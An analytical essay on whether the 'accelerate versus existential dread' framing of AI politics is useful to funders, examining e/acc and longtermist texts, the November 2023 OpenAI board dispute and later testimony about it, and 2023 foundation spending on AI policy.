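# Whether the "accelerate versus existential dread" framing of AI debates is useful for philanthropy and civil society

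## The two camps, and what it would mean for the framing to be useful

Since 2023, journalists, investors and some foundation staff have described the politics of artificial intelligence (AI) as a contest between two camps. Accelerationists hold that developers should build AI as fast as possible. Their opponents think that advanced AI may cause human extinction, and most of them want companies and governments to take more care. This picture spread after the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, removed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Prospect, for example, presented the episode as a debate between two rival schools. The phrase "accelerate versus existential dread" describes that split rather than naming a doctrine. *Existential Pessimism vs. Accelerationism*, an essay from Cosmos Institute, a non-profit for technologists, uses a similar phrase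 as its title and rejects both poles in favour of a philosophical "third way".

### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc, is an online movement whose name plays on effective altruism, a charitable movement. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, announced it on Twitter in May 2022 under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that several people replied by asking what e/acc was. In an online conversation in March 2023, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon recalled that the group had bonded over "ripping on EAs and AI safety". E/acc was thus founded partly on its quarrel with the other camp, so the press did not invent that quarrel.

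Jezos and bayeslord (also a pseudonym) set out the theory in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from a hypothesis they take from the physicist Jeremy England, that matter under a flow of energy tends to reorganise itself to capture more of the energy and turn more of it into entropy. They argue that life does this, that intelligence helps life do it better, and that capitalism, which they regard as a form of intelligence, does it on the scale of a civilisation. Their case against regulation draws on Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, under which the average fitness of a population improves at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. Regulators, they argue, work from crude models of a chaotic system and reduce its variance to manage it, which slows the search for useful technology. They conclude that it is better to let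 markets experiment and to speed the process up.

The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of both camps, replied in *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* (Truthdig, December 2023) that England's hypothesis is speculative, that England does not extend it to economics, and that a tendency of the universe does not give anyone a duty to assist it. Those objections apply to the physics, but the argument about markets and regulators does not depend on the physics, and the movement's best-known text relies mainly on a version of that argument.

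In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, Andreessen (2023) declared a belief in accelerationism, "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", and put Jezos and bayeslord first in a list of patron saints. Marc Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, so the endorsement came from someone with capital to invest. He wrote that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is "a form of murder".

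Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators capture only about 2% of the value they create, and concludes that innovation in a market system is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". By that reasoning, a rich person would often do more good by starting a company than a foundation. But the ratio only describes how gains are split between innovators and everyone else. It doesn't measure how those gains are distributed among everyone else, or what happens to people the technology harms, and many charities exist to help those people.

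Andreessen also names his enemies, which he says are ideas, not people. His opening list of twelve phrases starts with "existential risk" and also includes "Sustainable Development Goals", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics". He puts people who fear extinction on the same side as people who document biased software, along with much of the work that large foundations fund.

### The fear of extinction

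The other camp's best-known text is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published in May 2023. It calls reducing extinction risk from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the leading prize in computing. They also included Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose companies were building the technology. Roughly, the signatories fear that developers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do whatever people can do and do it better, before anyone knows how to control it.

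Many of the ideas behind this worry, and much of the money, come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that seeks to do the most good per dollar or hour. Its members began around 2009 with global poverty. Some of them later turned to the far future, reasoning that if humanity survives and spreads into space, nearly everyone who will ever live has yet to be born. On this view, called longtermism, extinction would prevent almost all the good there could ever be, so even a small reduction in its likelihood would do a great deal of good. The Cosmos Institute essay objects that this calculation guarantees its own conclusion, because a tiny probability multiplied by an unlimited loss outweighs every other consideration. That objection is fair against people who rely on tiny probabilities, but much weaker against someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten.

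Effective altruism and the extinction camp are not the same set of people. Torres thinks "longtermist" is a more accurate name for the camp because many effective altruists have little interest in AGI, and the movement's own surveys support the distinction. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* recounts that global health and poverty dominated the early surveys. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, AI risk had risen to a tie for first place, but at least half of respondents thought every cause on the list deserved significant resources or more.

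Torres also offers a map that contradicts Andreessen's. On a sheet five feet square, e/acc and EA would be about an inch apart, and both would be some three feet from AI ethics, which studies harms such as biased algorithms and the exploitation of workers. Longtermists and accelerationists both want civilisation to grow and to leave the planet, and both dread stagnation. Verdon has said that "EA and e/acc align on quite a few things". They disagree about the odds of an AI catastrophe, which Verdon puts at "zero or near zero", and about whether governments can help. Andreessen sorted people by whether they would restrain technology, and Torres by the future they hope for. Both approaches are defensible, but only Andreessen's puts AI ethicists in the same camp as EA.

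### Who says "doomer"

Accelerationists supplied much of the vocabulary. "Decel" is short for decelerationist, and Torres presumes it is also a play on "incel", an insult for embittered celibate men. The history of "doomer" is less clear, and the word may once have been harmless. *Some reasons to not say doomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that outsiders apply the word to people who seldom use it for themselves, that it sounds like "boomer", and that it turns a belief that evidence might change into an identity that people defend. Its author had thought a doomer was someone who puts the chance of disaster above 80% or so, but got different answers when asking people at a party.

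*What is an "AI doomer"?* distinguishes three senses of the term: someone who thinks extinction is plausible enough to make sacrifices to prevent, someone who thinks it highly probable, and someone who thinks it inevitable and not worth resisting. The loosest sense includes heads of AI companies, while hardly anyone in the field fits the strictest. Most people called doomers reject the label. Garrison Lovely, whose December 2025 article for MIT Technology Review is excerpted in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, found that many would rather call themselves advocates for AI safety. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told a podcast in July 2025 that the word makes him "very angry" (Lichtenberg 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). In the same interview, he called some doomers' claim that nobody can build AI safely "nonsense".

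### Two questions under one heading

Amodei's irritation reflects a real confusion. The two-camp picture conflates whether AI development should go faster or slower with whether attention should go to present harms or possible future catastrophes. It can lead people to assume that anyone who worries about extinction wants to slow down AI development.

People who fear catastrophe and build AI anyway are the clearest counterexample. Amodei said in that interview that the risks "are getting closer and closer", but he also resented the description "He wants to slow things down". In 2025 he asked for regulation and a "race to the top" in which companies compete to build safer systems. Salon (2024) was much harsher about this pattern, arguing that the loudest doomers had done more to accelerate AGI than the accelerationists had. Its first example was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and major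 backer of effective altruism, who has called AGI "by far the biggest risk" of the century. This charge is hard to prove because we can't observe whether AI would have moved more slowly without these people. But their careers show that a person can answer "future catastrophes" to the time question without answering "slower" to the speed question.

People who work on present harms are also hard to place in either camp. Lovely notes that the AI ethics camp favours regulation but tends to think that others overstate the pace of progress. People who doubt that AGI is coming have little reason to campaign about when it should arrive.

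### What a frame does, and what it leaves out

The communication scholar Robert Entman's account of framing fits this case best. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) wrote that framing an issue means selecting some aspects of it and making them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a particular view of it. Frames can define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgment and propose a remedy, though a given text need not do all four.

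Each camp names a problem and its cause, makes a moral judgment, and proposes a remedy. Accelerationists see the problem as stagnation, and blame regulators and the people who frighten regulators. They believe delay kills people, and they want markets left alone. Those who fear extinction see the problem as a technology that its makers may not be able to control, and blame a race that has moved faster than safety research. They believe the racers are risking everyone's lives, and they want safety research and regulation or, for some, a pause or a ban.

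Entman considered what a frame omits as important as what it includes. He cites an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the description said that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same average result. When it said that 400 would die, which is the same outcome, 22% did. His political example is closer to the AI case. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American news offered two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, war soon or sanctions with war probably later. Politicians and reporters argued vigorously over which was better. Negotiation got little coverage because it was outside the frame. It therefore won few supporters, and politicians felt no pressure to consider it.

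A story about two AI camps can work the same way. The shared problem becomes how fast to build, with "faster" and "slower" as the remedies, and the story leaves out who owns the systems, what they are for and who may refuse them. Chinasa Okolo's editorial in *Science*, *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI* (2025), begins with accelerationists on one side and "AI doomers" on the other, but then proposes public interest AI, which serves public goals under public or community control. The editorial asks for progress that is more equitable, sustainable and democratically accountable, rather than faster or slower.

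### The case for the framing, and four tests

Still, the framing has considerable merit. Governments face a real choice about speed, since they must either let a company train a more powerful system this year or make it wait. A foundation that funds campaigns on both sides of that decision has wasted some of its money. The people at both extremes also mean what they say, as Andreessen's writing shows.

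Sharp alternatives also move people. According to EBSCO's *Framing Theory*, scholars of social movements hold that a movement has to identify a problem, outline a solution and give people a reason to take part, and "slow down or we may all die" does all three. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning about extinction. Fortune (2026) reported that within about 48 hours the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former Treasury minister in the UK had called for a treaty on superintelligence. Fortune also pointed to Senator Bernie Sanders's legislation to pause AI, though that work seems to have been under way already. This is good evidence that a stark warning gets attention, but weaker evidence for the two-camp picture, since Cruz and Sanders agree on very little and neither had to join a camp to be alarmed.

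Whether the framing is useful to a funder or a campaign group depends on how they intend to use it, and four tests distinguish these uses. The first is accuracy, meaning whether the framing describes what organisations believe. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, is hard to place in either camp. IPPR's *Acceleration is not a strategy* (2026) accepts that AI will be "utterly transformative", as both camps do, and rejects acceleration, as only one does. But its complaint is that the AI ecosystem is "fundamentally misaligned with the public interest", which is neither camp's main worry.

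The framing helps with prediction only if knowing a group's camp tells you more about what it funds or advocates than you could have guessed anyway. For example, if you already know that an organisation is a trade union, you can make a decent guess at its view of workplace surveillance, so the camp label would have to improve on that guess.

Guidance is a harder standard to meet, because the framing must help a funder choose between two grants. Suppose one applicant is a law clinic for people wrongly denied benefits by software, and the other is a team that tests new models for dangerous abilities. The framing covers the testers but not the clinic, so a funder who relies on it may overlook the clinic without ever judging it. The framing also doesn't help a funder firmly in the extinction camp choose between the testers and a campaign for a treaty, since both are on the same side.

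The last test, consequences, concerns how the framing affects alliances, trust and attention, whether or not it is true. In the spring of 2024, Mike Kubzansky, who runs the philanthropic group Omidyar Network, counted three camps, adding the researchers and civil society groups that work on present harms. He called the contest among them "profoundly unhelpful" because it distracts from writing rules. He pointed out that two of the three want guardrails but fight each other anyway. The MacArthur Foundation's *Countering the AI Arms Race* contains a similar complaint about a debate that people often see as a binary choice. These are funders' impressions, and Kubzansky named no bill or coalition that had failed because of the infighting. Researchers have separately studied whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms. It is easier to observe alliances, such as groups from different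 camps signing the same letters and lobbying for the same bills.

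## OpenAI, November 2023: a boardroom dispute reported as a war of ideas

A fight over who should run OpenAI brought the two-camp framing into general news coverage, and the company's unusual legal structure made that fight possible. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm to raise money for computing power, and the charity's board controlled both. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that OpenAI's directors owed their duties to the charity's purpose, whereas directors of an ordinary company look after its shareholders. Investors agreed to cap their profits at up to a hundred times their stake, and OpenAI advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". On paper, the board could dismiss the chief executive for the sake of the mission without asking Microsoft, which had committed $10 billion.

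OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University.

### Five days

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman. OpenAI (2023) said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and gave no examples. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It took the chairmanship from Brockman, who resigned from the company the same day. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before Altman did, according to The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world*.

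Altman spent the weekend negotiating. On Sunday he posted a photograph of himself in the office with a visitor's badge, which many people took as a sign that he was coming back. Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023) reports that the board instead hired Emmett Shear, former head of the video-streaming site Twitch. Shear was OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

On Monday, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research unit there. OpenAI's staff threatened in a letter to follow them unless the board resigned, and told the directors they were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" (InformationWeek, *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*). By that evening, 747 of the 770 employees had signed (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023), including Murati and Sutskever. Sutskever had helped remove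 Altman three days earlier, but now wrote in a post that he had "never intended to harm OpenAI" (Fortune, 2023).

By Tuesday night Altman was chief executive again. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. But neither Altman nor Brockman regained a board seat at that point, and the new directors agreed to investigate the affair. Microsoft gained a seat as a non-voting observer. Shear, whose job had lasted about 72 hours, wrote on X that he was "deeply pleased" and that this was "the pathway that maximized safety" (Fortune, 2023).

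### How reporters found two camps

During those five days the directors would not explain themselves, so reporters had to rely on rumour. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that Altman and Sutskever disagreed about how fast to commercialise AI and how to limit harm to the public. The lead was real but thin, and it fit a story many technology writers already knew.

That weekend, The Economist called the dismissal the most dramatic sign yet of a divide between "doomers" and "boomers", its word for the accelerationist side. By Monday, The Asia Business Daily, a South Korean newspaper, had relayed the account in *Altman Dismissal Crisis as Result of Culture War*.

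The original article's account was more careful than its labels. It described the board's reasons as unclear and Altman as having some sympathy with both sides. It also noted that the worried companies tended to be ahead in the market and to sell closed models, while the enthusiasts tended to be catching up and to prefer open-source software, which others can copy and adapt. Stricter rules would suit the companies in the lead. On that account, a company's market position explains which camp it is in at least as well as its philosophy does.

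Kevin Roose of the New York Times summed up the result as "Team Capitalism won. Team Leviathan lost." in a column that Portside reposted as *A.I. Belongs to the Capitalists Now*. In the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI's drama marks a new and scary era in artificial intelligence* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson conceded that the public might never learn what had happened, but thought the most likely explanation was that directors objected to Altman's commercial emphasis and headlong rush. CJR considered several competing theories in *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023), including a rumoured research breakthrough and a quarrel over an academic paper by Toner, and concluded that those in favour of accelerating research "appear to have won the day".

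The Scientific American opinion piece *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* called Altman's return "a resounding victory for 'effective accelerationists'". Its evidence was that investors and Microsoft had got their way and that businesspeople now filled the board. But a venture fund with money in OpenAI had good reason to want Altman back, whether or not its partners had heard of effective accelerationism. The piece also says that nobody knew why the board had fired him, beyond a conflict between the charity and the business. Its evidence supports a victory for investors, but connects the movement to that victory mostly by association.

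Shear described the technology industry's divide better than most of the coverage did, in a summary he posted on the Friday, before OpenAI hired him. According to PYMNTS's *What Does it Mean to be Good for Humanity?*, he wrote that people think AI is either about as important as the internet or a million times more powerful, and on that basis want to speed it up or slow it down. The two questions allow four positions, which PYMNTS called a quadrant. Someone can think AI is no more important than the internet and still want to restrain it. PYMNTS also warned that the affair would not divide cleanly into accelerationists and decelerationists.

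Gina Helfrich of the University of Edinburgh comes close to that neglected position. In *Casting new light on the war between AI 'doomers' and 'boomers'*, she pointed out that both camps expect AGI soon, and that she does not. She wanted regulators to attend to harms AI already causes, such as psychological damage to the gig workers who clean up its output, biased results, and heavy water use and carbon emissions. People who shared her view had just organised an "AI Fringe" around the British government's AI Safety Summit, and ten foundations had pledged money for AI in the public interest that same month, but the story of doomers and boomers leaves them all out.

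Ethan Zuckerman made a similar complaint in an essay for Prospect. He wrote that the debate was worth understanding "if only to know what questions are dominating discussions" in AI companies, then turned to whose knowledge goes into the systems, a question the debate leaves out. The Washington Post and the Allen Institute for AI had examined a collection of text from 15 million websites that companies use to train AI, and Zuckerman found that it leaned heavily towards rich countries, especially the United States and Britain. Correcting that requires working with people in poorer countries, however fast AI develops. Still, both critics took the two camps as their starting point, and so helped to make the labels familiar.

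### What the people involved have said since

The best early evidence against the story came from Shear, before most of these articles appeared. In a postscript to his message on taking the job, which Axios printed in full, he wrote that he had checked the board's reasoning and that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". He added that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for "commercializing our awesome models". Shear had nervous staff and customers to reassure, and "specific" leaves open a more general disagreement about safety, but what came out later mostly supports his account.

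In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the previous board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, "the pace of development", or the company's finances. That contradicts the view that the dispute was about speed. The firm also found that the previous board had stated its reasons accurately in November, that it had acted within its powers but without a full inquiry, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

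This warrants caution because OpenAI released only the summary of the report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted, and the board that commissioned it had an interest in an explanation that involved no danger. Toner and McCauley had the opposite interest, yet they also described a problem of honesty. In a joint response quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman* (2024), they wrote that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

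Toner gave four examples in an interview that May, which Hetzner (2024) covered in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. She said the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She also said he repeatedly gave them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes and, after she published her paper, lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. The ChatGPT example is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI reportedly expected little from what it called a "low-key research preview". Only the third example is about safety, and Toner's complaint there was that the board could not tell how well the processes worked.

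Sutskever testified in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had written the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year and was waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

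The testimony also weakened Sutskever's own case. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, and he had not checked her accounts with the other people involved. One section concerned whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to pass the company's Deployment Safety Board. By 2025 Sutskever conceded that he did not know whether it had passed, or what Altman's position had been. So even the part of the memo that sounds most like a fight over safety was based on hearsay. But Sutskever had little motive to exaggerate Altman's faults by then. He still held a stake in OpenAI, worth about $7 billion by his own estimate at the trial, and thought that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

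The case reached a jury in Oakland in spring 2026. Toner testified by video that the directors had talked of "a pattern of behavior" and that there was "no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, 2026). Murati complained that Altman told one person one thing and the next person the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman replied that there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he "never got clarity" about the supposed lack of candour (*Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*).

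No court has decided who was right. Fortune (2026) reported that jurors rejected Musk's claims after two hours because he had filed too late. They did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, let alone on whether Altman had lied to his directors in 2023.

### What is left of the war of ideas

Some evidence does support the original story. A Slashdot summary of an extract from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* reports that Altman had seemed to be trying to bypass safety processes "for expediency". Sutskever told three directors that he did not think Altman should "have the finger on the button for AGI". He later confirmed under oath that when executives warned during the crisis that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. The staff had alleged something similar in their letter. Sutskever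 also testified that on the Saturday or Sunday the directors held a call with Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, and that Toner seemed the keenest on the idea. The talks soon ended over practical obstacles.

People who were indifferent to the dangers of AGI would probably not have talked this way. The directors' fears help to explain why a chief executive's honesty mattered so much to them, and perhaps why they were willing to risk the company. But "this man should not be in charge of AGI" is a judgement about a person, and someone could make it whether they wanted AGI next year or never. The proposed merger with Anthropic also suggests that the dispute was not about whether to build AGI, because Anthropic was building the same kind of technology. On the accuracy test, the framing describes some of the directors' beliefs but is largely wrong about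 why they dismissed the chief executive.

The framing would not have helped much with prediction either, because a reader who knew only each person's camp would have guessed wrong about several of them. Shear is the clearest case. *Doomer vs Accelerationist* (Waite, 2023) quotes an August 2023 post in which he called himself a doomer who was "basically e/acc on literally everything" except building human-level AI. He publicly favoured a slowdown, yet he took over the company best known for moving fast, promised to support its products, and welcomed Altman back. D'Angelo voted to fire Altman and then sat on the board that rehired him. Murati supplied the evidence against Altman and signed the letter demanding his return. Altman had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction six months before the dispute.

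### Whether a charity can restrain its own company

The legal scholar Katharina Pistor took a different lesson from the same week, writing in Project Syndicate's *In AI, Capital Wins Again* that a non-profit had "failed spectacularly to keep its for-profit offspring on a leash". The board lost even though, as WilmerHale agreed, it had the legal right to dismiss Altman.

The Harvard chapter has the fullest explanation. It starts from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's theory of "amoral drift", which holds that companies with a social mission tend to shed it over time because shareholders can sell to a bidder who promises higher profits. To protect the mission, Hart and Zingales suggest moving power from shareholders to the board or to a controlling owner, which is roughly what OpenAI had done. But the chapter argues that OpenAI left its board exposed to "superstakeholders", people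 and firms that the company cannot do without and that have a large share in its future profits. OpenAI's employees held equity, and Microsoft supplied much of the company's funding and computing power.

The 747 signatures on the letter threatening to leave are very weak evidence of how many employees wanted AI to go faster. Many may have signed because they liked Altman or feared losing a lot of money. Within hours of the dismissal, the investment firm Thrive suspended a planned deal and suggested that employees would get their payouts only if Altman returned, according to a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz (copy on Readwise). Colleagues called and messaged staff who hesitated over the letter, pleading with them to sign. A writer for Fortune (2023) understood that one of the venture capital firms had helped draft it. Other investors were looking into legal action,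 and Microsoft's job offers made the threat believable.

A simpler explanation is that this board handled the firing badly. Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced. They didn't warn their largest investor, and they never gave staff a reason that might have won them over. Perhaps better-prepared directors would have prevailed. One case can't settle this, but according to the chapter, the same pressure will arise at Anthropic, where a trust for the benefit of humanity was due to choose most of the directors. If that is right, the weakness has little to do with which camp a company's founders belong to.

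If the events of 2023 were about speed, a foundation that disliked the outcome should pay for campaigns to slow AI down, but if they were about control, it should pay for lawyers who can press state attorneys general. Typically only attorneys general and a charity's own directors can enforce the charity's duties in court. The problem of control would also arise at a hospital or museum that owned a profitable business, and it would have arisen at OpenAI if the directors had fired Altman for moving too slowly.

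When OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the charity's control of the business, more than 30 experts, including nine former employees, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to step in. Fortune lists Geoffrey Hinton, who fears extinction, and Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, among the signatories of their letter, *Not For Private Gain*. Andreessen's map had them as allies, but Torres's puts people who fear extinction far from AI ethicists. They could both sign because the letter was about who should control OpenAI and left open how fast the company should develop AI.

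A non-profit board still has formal control of OpenAI, but its new members press harder for returns to investors and are unlikely to try to dismiss Altman again, according to Olson (2026) in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*. Altman could truthfully boast at the trial of having helped to build an "extremely large charity", since the OpenAI Foundation is now very rich, but its wealth doesn't show that it could overrule him.

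### "Doomers have lost"

When Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* treated his departure as the end of the contest. Axios reported that accelerationists controlled much of the industry's money and were "calling the shots". It said Altman could still sound worried but "acts like an accelerationist", and that fears of runaway AI had come to look far-fetched as the public got used to the limits of the chatbots then on sale. The article also counted AI ethicists among the losers. It judged that companies had sidelined them while the dangers they had warned about, such as discrimination and falsehood, grew.

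This was a fair account of who was making decisions in Silicon Valley that spring, but its verdict on the argument was premature, partly because it relied on the shortcomings of 2024's products. Fortune reported that in September 2026 Altman ruled out a public share offering that year because concerns about AI safety made it an "ill-advised moment". By then he was one of several heads of AI companies who backed a slowdown.

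## Two pools of foundation money in 2023

Foundations were funding work on AI policy well before the dispute at OpenAI made the two camps famous. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of work on extinction risk, concentrated on future catastrophes. Ten other foundations formed a coalition that dealt mainly with harms AI was already causing. Neither group wanted AI companies to move as fast as they liked, so their funding did not follow the split in the headlines between accelerating AI and dreading it.

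### Open Philanthropy's fellows in Washington

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gives away money mostly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022 with nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay people who work in Congress and the federal government.

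Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had three chief lieutenants on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a licence to work on advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and in the spring of 2023 it gave $15.5 million to the RAND Corporation for research on AI and biosecurity.

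Some critics objected to the issues the network wanted Congress to focus on. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley, feared that talk of existential danger would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress would give the subject one burst of attention and then move on. If he was right, the first agenda to take hold would last for years.

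Others objected to the funder's ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, a senior Open Philanthropy official sat on Anthropic's board, and the funder's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president. Raji argued that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply.

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that the funder had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows. He said that the OpenAI grant had paid for safety work and bought no shares, and that many of Open Philanthropy's grantees did not share its worries about catastrophe. He also argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden the richest companies and spare smaller developers, who build less dangerous systems. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back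 into philanthropy. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said that the fellowship had no policy goals and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risk.

The answer about screening is only partly convincing. Politico found a document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it added that it did not expect any particular worldview. That wording can attract applicants with those interests even if nobody screens for beliefs. But the fellows Zwetsloot described in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) had more varied backgrounds than one would expect from a programme that cared only about extinction. They included people working on equity audits of AI tools and on technology infrastructure in Africa, and one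 who helped run the government's free COVID test programme.

Horizon's independence is also a matter of degree. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policies, and that Open Philanthropy would be one funder among several. But he did not tell Politico what share of Horizon's budget still came from its first funder. Tax filings compiled in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million in 2023, more than any other funder listed. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as a separate organisation, so the Good Ventures grant would have covered more than four such years.

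Levine's argument about licensing depends on where the government sets the threshold. As he said, a rule that covers only the few most powerful models would not affect start-ups. But a start-up that grew would eventually need a licence, and the incumbents would already have theirs. Anthropic disagreed with its supposed allies about licensing, which Jack Clark, one of its founders, had publicly opposed in June because it "looks like picking winners".

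Four days after Politico's article, Fortune wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". That was somewhat unfair, because Politico had found much of its evidence on the public websites of Horizon and Open Philanthropy. But a RAND researcher had sent a detailed licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staff and asked other recipients to keep it off the public internet, so the suspicion of secrecy had some basis.

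In December, Bordelon (2023) reported in Politico's *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were doing much the same thing, covering about 35% of the cost of six more AI fellows in the Senate through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. A former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI had proposed the scheme over dinner in July. Horizon contributed $150,000 to it, and two of the senators who took these fellows already had one from Horizon. TechCongress, an older programme that had stopped taking corporate money, got some of its funding from the Ford Foundation, which belonged to the coalition of ten.

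So a Senate office could borrow an AI expert funded by a donor worried about extinction, by the industry, or by a foundation worried about present harms. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to both the Open Philanthropy fellows and the industry's because he thought congressional staff should not write laws in which their funders have an interest. His argument doesn't depend on any view about extinction. Both critics and defenders of the fellowships blamed Congress for not paying for enough experts of its own. That shortage seems to have lasted, since the Horizon Fellowship was still recruiting in August 2026 for jobs starting in 2027.

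### The ten foundations' $200 million

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the other pool on 1 November 2023, as the British government's AI Safety Summit opened. Its members were the Ford, MacArthur, Packard, Mozilla, Kapor and Heising-Simons foundations, along with Omidyar Network, the Open Society Foundations, Democracy Fund and the Wallace Global Fund. In a joint statement in the MacArthur Foundation's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest*, they wrote that AI was already causing "significant and tangible harms", often to marginalised communities.

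The foundations promised to align their grants with five areas of need that Harris had named: protecting democracy and rights, using AI for the public good, giving workers a say, holding AI companies to account, and developing international rules. They would also coordinate new projects and meet in 2024 to review progress. They did not ask anyone to slow AI down, and they planned to pay for some AI development, so long as it served the public.

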